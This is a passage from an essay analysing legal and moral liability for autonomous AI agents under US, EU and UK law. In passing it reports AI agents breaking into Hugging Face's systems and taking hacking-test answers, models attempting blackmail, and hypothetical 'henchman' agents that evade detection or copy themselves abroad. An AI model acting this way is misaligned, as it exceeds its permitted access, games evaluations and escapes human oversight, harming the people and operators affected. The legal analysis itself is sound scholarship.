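Those two answers are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose a bakery's AI agent orders flour by breaking into a supplier's computer. The baker is not allowed to argue that the agent is the real culprit. But if she tells the court that she didn't know what it was doing, because it worked alone at night and told her nothing, she is using its autonomy as evidence of her ignorance. If the claim against her requires that she knew, the court presumably has to consider that evidence. If the claim requires only carelessness, the same evidence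 could count against her, since she let an agent with internet access work all night unsupervised.

The California law is therefore more useful for claims based on carelessness than for a claim like LASST's, which depends on knowledge. OpenAI might also argue that the section covers harm to the *plaintiff*, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers rather than LASST's. LASST would have to persuade the court that the money and time it spent count as such harm.

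Like the reply that Himmelreich and others gave to Matthias, the law directs attention from the machine to the people who chose to build or use it. But the legislature was deciding who should answer a lawsuit, not who deserves blame, so a baker who took every reasonable precaution would be no more blameworthy after January 1 than before.

### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would require

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. Reports differ on whether the senators had already introduced the bill. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote of plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had done so.

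The bill would require different mental states of operators and developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, gives these conditions:

| | What they must have known | What else the prosecution or plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking | The damage or loss |
| Developer | Knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking |

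Both could face criminal as well as civil liability. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

The standard for developers is much lower than the present Act's. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the agent to enter a particular computer, or knew that it had. "Should have known" describes negligence, though Hawley had told his colleagues that the bill was about "reckless" design. Most leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability. A developer that avoided such tests to stay ignorant would gain nothing, because it should have known. Most cases would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

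Under this standard, OpenAI would have had a harder time defending itself in July, since it was testing the ability in question. The bill could not apply to that break-in, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish past conduct under a new criminal law. But in a similar future case, the court would examine how well the company had isolated the test and why it had reduced the safeguards, which are also the right questions to ask about moral blame.

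The standard for operators protects an office manager who does not know that her scheduling agent can hack. Its wording is odd, at least in this summary, because "recklessly" seems to describe the agent and not the operator. If Congress used the word in the Model Penal Code's sense, a court could not convict a human operator without first deciding whether an agent can consciously disregard a risk. It would be simpler to ask whether the *operator* had disregarded the risk.

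Negligence is a controversial basis for criminal punishment even when the defendant caused the harm herself. Under this bill, a developer could be punished for failing to prevent something its product did. Hart's test of fair opportunity suggests that this could still be just, provided the developer was able to install the safeguards and had good reason to. Punishing a small developer would be much harder to justify if nobody in the industry yet knew how to build those safeguards.

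According to LaCasse, Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested giving people a clearer right to sue over attacks by AI agents. His strict liability rule would not have covered a data theft like the one at Hugging Face.

The bill's prospects looked uncertain. Roll Call reported that most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The White House preferred voluntary safety commitments, which several AI executives had signed that week and Trump called "morally binding". Such commitments create no liability, but they give the public a definite reason to blame a company that breaks them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic was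 warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

### When a human being committed the crime

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged a man with the killings, and Uthmeier is investigating whether the company assisted him through ChatGPT.

If the man is guilty, there is no responsibility gap, because he can bear the blame. The company's share of the blame would usually depend on whether it wanted the crime to succeed. If a man buying a rope tells the shopkeeper what it is for, and she advises him on the knot, a jury might well infer that she wanted to help. A chatbot can give the same advice without anyone at the company reading the conversation. The prosecutor would then have to find a person at OpenAI who wanted the crime to succeed, which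 seems very unlikely, or rely on a law that requires less.

Civil law often requires less. In a separate lawsuit, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier is relying partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Lotz reports that in September he also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A judge could consider that request without deciding whether anyone at the company had meant to help a killer.

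## Should legal responsibility turn on capability or on mind?

The OpenAI cases are hard mainly because the laws involved require that someone knew or intended something. A legislature could avoid this by writing laws that depend on what an AI system can do and how well people manage the risk. On this capability view, a court would not need to find a guilty mind in the machine or in anyone behind it. Critics reply that a person's state of mind is part of some wrongs, and that payment cannot do everything that blame does.

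### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, state the capability view in full. They worry that people could use AI to escape the law. Suppose a newspaper replaces a reporter who knowingly invents crimes with a program that also invents them. If liability depends on intent and the program has none, the newspaper may face less risk of liability than before. Ayres and Balkin think nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

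They would rely on two methods that courts already use, which are ascribing an intention to someone regardless of what she had in mind and holding her to an objective standard, such as the care a reasonable person would take. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human being would be liable only if she acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would instead have to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee who manages someone else's money, the same standard would apply when a program does the work.

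The people behind a program could be liable because it acted on their behalf, because they trained or supervised it badly, or because they offered it to others when a reasonable person would have known it might do harm. The first would be a form of vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs an employee commits at work.

Defamation shows how this would work. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in ChatGPT. They would treat ChatGPT like a badly designed product and consider whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training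 text, testing the model, filtering its output and warning users. Walters lost in May 2025, partly because he had shown neither negligence nor actual malice by OpenAI, so an objective standard would not necessarily have helped him.

Ayres and Balkin treat copyright similarly. Damages for "willful" infringement can reach $150,000 per work, but a program has no will. They would let an AI company defend its copying as fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement, such as installing filters that block long copied passages.

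Although objective standards are convenient, the law sometimes considers what people were thinking. Ayres and Balkin argue that it does so to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who had sent menacing messages had some awareness of their threatening nature. Without that rule, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging where the limit is. A program has no such freedom to lose and does not hold back speech out of fear.

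This is a better argument than the claim that AI programs have no intentions, which looks less secure now that agents show considerable functional intent. Even an agent with elaborate plans would not need protection from self-censorship, but the people who use it might. Suppose a blogger writes about a senator with a chatbot's help. If the blogger had worked alone, the senator would have to prove actual malice. Ayres and Balkin say that people who use a chatbot should not publish what they reasonably *should* know is false, which is closer to a negligence standard. Under that standard, the blogger might drop a true story because she could not fully verify it, and the malice rule exists to prevent that kind of self-censorship.

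The presumption that foreseeable consequences are intended also goes too far. The legal authority that Ayres and Balkin cite for it covers only results that a person knows are substantially certain. A chatbot will foreseeably get some drug doses wrong, but a court should not treat every such mistake as a deliberate poisoning. Their proposal already relies mostly on an objective standard of care, which avoids this problem.

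### Laws that already leave the mind out

Courts decide product liability claims without considering whether the product has intentions, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies the same approach to software. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer cannot disclaim responsibility for what a machine learns later.

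Proving a defect in a neural network could be nearly impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive makes it easier. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot escape liability with a disclaimer. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for AI, since researchers understand so little of how large models work.

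Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for work are excluded. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company. A woman whose bank's software unfairly refused her a loan could not claim either, because she has suffered none of the listed harms.

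The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text gave December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.) Member states have until December 9 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Sweden will probably be late, since the bill a parliamentary committee endorsed in November would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Britain is further behind, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* invites comments on provisional proposals until January 14, 2027.

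The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act sets duties and fines without giving an injured person a claim for compensation.

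In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a US federal judge let most claims against a chatbot company proceed without having to decide whether the chatbot understood its user or meant him any harm. Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. He had become deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented people. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

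### Thresholds for powerful models

Product liability applies after somebody is hurt, but other laws impose duties on developers in advance. They use training computation as a rough guide to a model's capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. These rules have applied since August 2025. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers that exceed it and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents.

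Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model as roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. This is just above the European threshold and well below California's. If the developer trained an equally capable model with half the computation, that model would fall below both.

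The thresholds are therefore crude, and they get cruder as training methods improve. They also ignore what a model can reach once people start using it. But a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not pose the risks in question, and lets the Commission add a model below it.

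A law could instead refer directly to a dangerous ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. OpenAI also urged Congress in September to pass mandatory capability-based rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026). Such a rule would fit the danger better, but it would depend on tests that a model might recognize as tests.

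Exceeding a threshold does not guarantee that a law covers what goes wrong. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in (cited in Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

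Mental state also plays some part in SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human did it. Those crimes all require *mens rea*. To apply the definition, an official may have to imagine a person behaving as the model did and decide what that person would have intended.

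### Strict liability and the decision to deploy

Anyone who accepts the capability view still has to choose between two rules for compensation. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under civil strict liability it pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already impose strict liability for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes adding advanced AI to the list because precautions cannot eliminate its risk to digital infrastructure.

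The economist Steven Shavell explained the main difference between the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose an operator can earn 100 by deploying an AI agent. If it takes no precautions, the expected harm to other people is 200. Precautions cost 10 and reduce the expected harm to 95.

| | With precautions | Without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of precautions | 10 | 0 |
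| Expected harm to others | 95 | 200 |
| Operator's gain under negligence | 90 | −100 |
| Operator's gain under strict liability | −5 | −100 |
| Gain to everyone together | −5 | −100 |

Under a negligence rule, spending 10 to prevent 105 of harm is reasonable, so an operator that skips the precautions is negligent and has to pay. If it takes them, it owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it gains 90 and deploys the agent, even though society as a whole loses 5. Under strict liability, the operator would bear that loss itself, so it would not deploy. Negligence gives people a reason to do a dangerous thing carefully, and strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether to do it at all.

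A court could reach the same result under negligence if it considered whether deploying the agent at all was reasonable, and Ayres and Balkin want the law to cover the choice to use AI. But the court would then have to estimate the total benefits and harms of the operator's business. Under strict liability, the operator makes that estimate, and it usually has better information than the court.

The example assumes that the operator can pay. Suppose the harm is a single disaster costing 10,000, with a 2% chance of happening without precautions and a 0.95% chance with them. The expected harm is still 200 without precautions and 95 with them, but an operator with only 600 can never lose more than that.

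| Operator that can pay at most 600 | With precautions | Without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under negligence | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 0.02 × 600 = 88 |
| Gain under strict liability | 100 − 10 − 0.0095 × 600 = 84.3 | 100 − 0.02 × 600 = 88 |

This operator deploys the agent under either rule, but it takes the precautions only under negligence, because there they free it from all liability. So strict liability can make a company less careful than negligence would when the company cannot pay for the disaster it might cause.

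This is a serious problem for AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that damages for killing a million people would bankrupt the company responsible, and that nobody could sue over human extinction. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but full cover would cost a careful operator at least 95, which would again make the deployment unprofitable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for advanced AI. He has also proposed extra damages when a company causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that it pays for some of the risk while it still has money.

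Shavell's example also assumes that victims can prove what caused their losses. If they could prove it only half the time, the careful operator under strict liability would expect to pay 47.5 instead of 95. It would then gain 42.5 by deploying, so it would deploy. Victims of AI agents could well have trouble proving causation. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI itself did not realize for nearly a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The European presumptions about defects and causes would help more claims succeed.

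Victims suing for negligence face another obstacle, because a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange way its agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers put accuracy and efficiency first. It proposes that courts recognize a duty of care to people injured by autonomous agents, without requiring each victim to prove that the harm was foreseeable to establish that duty. Courts would still consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer had breached the duty and whether the injury was too remote.

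Strict liability may also prevent useful work. Suppose the agent in Shavell's example gives the public a further benefit worth 20 that the operator cannot charge for. Deploying it with precautions would leave society 15 better off overall, but the operator would still lose 5 and so would not deploy it. Developers who give their models away are an extreme case of this. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might not work. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where the possible harm is large and falls on outsiders, and where the company can pay or insure. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, had predicted that strict liability would struggle to win support, but the break-ins have evidently changed some minds.

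### Wrongs that depend on intent

A used-car dealer who misreads an odometer may write the same advertisement as one who lies about the mileage. The buyer loses the same amount either way, but only the liar has committed fraud. A legal test based only on reasonable care would leave out the worst part of the liar's conduct, which is the intent to deceive.

American discrimination law also distinguishes intent from effect. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a police recruitment test did not violate the Constitution merely because Black applicants failed it more often. They also had to show a discriminatory purpose. Under employment statutes, however, an employer can be liable for a test with unequal effects if it cannot justify using it. Suppose a landlord's AI agent turns away more applicants from one ethnic group. It may be applying an income rule that affects the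 groups differently, or it may be rejecting people based on the ethnicity it infers from their names. Rejected families lose the flat either way, which is a good reason to have laws about effects. But anyone who has to repair the agent, or decide whether the landlord set it up to discriminate, needs to know why it rejected them.

Intent matters for blame as well as for repair. Suppose two companies each cause a million dollars of harm with a faulty agent. One missed the fault despite careful testing, and the other found it and hid it from its customers. Strict liability makes both pay a million dollars, but few of the victims would think the payment settled the matter with the second company.

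Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a criminal conviction publicly condemns what happened. A court can also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. Regulators could have powers like these without any conviction, so the condemnation is the real reason to use criminal law. Condemnation is fair only if somebody did something wrong, and that depends on what people at the company knew, wanted or should have realized, not on whether their AI agent had a mind.

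### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), agree that people should answer for AI agents but would also place legal duties on the agents. They call something a "legal actor" if it can act and owes duties, whether or not it has rights. Infants have rights but almost no duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues think something could also have duties but no rights. They think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and if it could tell that somebody was about to commit murder with it. AI agents can read laws, reason about them and adjust what they do. This is functional understanding, so the proposal depends on a capability, though a rather mental one.

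O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about what they call an "AI henchman", an agent so loyal that it breaks the law whenever this helps its user and it expects to get away with it. Making the user liable discourages a henchman only from crimes that somebody is likely to detect. User liability works even less well in government, where officials often have legal immunity. Today a ruler who gives an unlawful order needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, but that check would disappear if henchmen staffed the government. The researchers would therefore require people to show that agents follow the law, even when instructed to break it, before using them in the most sensitive roles.

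Many laws require a mental state, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts could infer an agent's functional intent from its instructions, its written reasoning and perhaps its internal activity. If that failed, legislators could write a version of the law for agents that left out the mental state. For example, the Model Penal Code makes it an offence to obtain property with a false or misleading written statement if one knows, or is reckless about, its falsity or misleading nature. The version for agents could forbid false statements. The usual objection to strict criminal liability, that it condemns the innocent, has little force against a design rule for software. But an agent that repeated a supplier's false label would break the rule even if it were well designed, so its developer would still need a legal excuse.

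One reason to give agents legal duties, even if people bear all the consequences, is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. An agent with no duties can commit no wrong, so its user might have nothing to answer for. Duties would fill that gap and give designers a standard to aim for. But they would not make agents obey, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default. The models that wrote that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it might have disregarded a statute too.

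### Two proposals from the summer of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Slabe proposed a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The proposal is based on a British offence under which a large organization is guilty if somebody acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions.

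The other proposal, from a July post on the forum LessWrong titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, is to treat whatever an AI agent does as the act of whoever deployed it. If a crime requires intent, the court would consider whether the *agent* intended the act, "even if no-one at the company did so". OpenAI would therefore be guilty of hacking Hugging Face if its agents had meant to break in.

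The two proposals give different results when a company's conduct does not match its agent's. Suppose an agent causes serious harm of a kind that is a crime only if somebody intends it.

| Company's precautions | What the agent did | Failure to prevent | Attributed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Planned the harm | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Reasonable | Blundered | Not guilty | Not guilty |
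| Poor | Planned the harm | Guilty | Guilty |
| Poor | Blundered | Guilty | Not guilty |

Failure to prevent depends on what the company did, so it matches what most people would think the company deserved. Attributed intent depends on the agent's plans, so it can convict a careful company and acquit a careless one. One commenter in the forum discussion accepted that he should pay if his dog bit someone, but thought it "frankly deranged" to treat him as if he had intentionally bitten the victim himself. The post's author answered that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. But another commenter pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. The employee can also go to prison himself.

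Attributing intent would also make trials difficult. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that anyone could persuade twelve jurors that a program intended anything. If jurors did find intent, developers would have another reason not to keep records of their agents' reasoning, and someone who ran an agent at home could become a criminal because of a plan he knew nothing about. The author was willing to be lenient with individuals, but that concedes much of the objection.

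The idea works better in civil law. An employer already has to compensate a customer cheated by her clerk, even though she isn't considered dishonest herself. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would have applied similar reasoning to some AI developers. It would have made them strictly liable for certain harms if their model's conduct would have counted as negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime had an adult of sound mind done the same. The developer would have had to compensate the victim but would not have received a criminal record.

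Slabe's offence has weaknesses too. It could apply even when nobody has a guilty mind, whereas the British version still involves a fraudster who does. Slabe accepts that it is in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove it took care, much like the rule that spared most of the careful dairies. That is easier to justify than strict criminal liability, but it depends on knowing which precautions are reasonable. Slabe says a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, which seems too confident while the industry has so few settled standards.

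According to a LessWrong commenter, negligence liability may also discourage companies from looking for risks, because their findings could later be used to show carelessness. Slabe's reversed burden of proof partly solves this, since a company that had never tested its agent would struggle to prove it had been careful.

The offence might not have covered the case that prompted it. The agents reportedly took answers to a hacking test, which Porcaro describes as a fairly benign loss of data, and this could easily fall below the threshold for harm. The offence also covers only companies that both develop and deploy a system, so it would not cover a hospital that bought an agent and connected it to morphine pumps without testing it. The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, deals with developers and operators separately.

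### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

If AI agents can owe duties, a legislature could go further and make them legal persons, able to own property and to sue or be sued in their own names. Their lack of a mind is not a decisive objection, because the law already gives this status to things without minds, including companies and, in some countries, rivers and Hindu idols.

Most legal scholars reject the idea for more practical reasons. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. A company or an idol acts through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. Calling it a legal person would let a victim name it in her claim, but would not provide a representative, assets or a way to stop the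 agent.

Legal personhood for AI agents could also protect the wrong people. Suppose a trading firm sets up its agent as a separate legal person with $10,000 in its account, and the agent causes $1 million of losses. If the agent alone is liable, the victims recover 1% of their losses and the firm keeps its past profits.

The best argument for personhood concerns agents that no human being controls. Suppose someone releases an agent that earns money by writing software and pays for its own servers, and then dies. Ayres and Balkin would look for the people behind the agent, but no one is left to find. Rajagopalan tested five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, and found that all of them fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer. An agent that owned property could at least pay damages. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*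 that advanced systems able to own property and make enforceable contracts would also have something to lose, so they might do better by cooperating with people than by fighting them.

This argument requires the agent to adjust its plans to protect what it has, but not to feel anything. It also assumes that courts could reach the agent's money, but an agent that could copy itself to another country might move its savings there too. Rajagopalan would rather prevent ownerless agents from arising. Drawing on the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries, she proposes that agents be registered, traceable and backed by someone able to pay, and that authorities be able to suspend them. A criminal could ignore these rules, so some ownerless agents would probably still appear. Even then, a court might not need to make the agent a legal person. Courts can already seize a ship to pay for the damage it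 has done, without giving the ship any rights, and a legislature could let them seize an agent's account in the same way.
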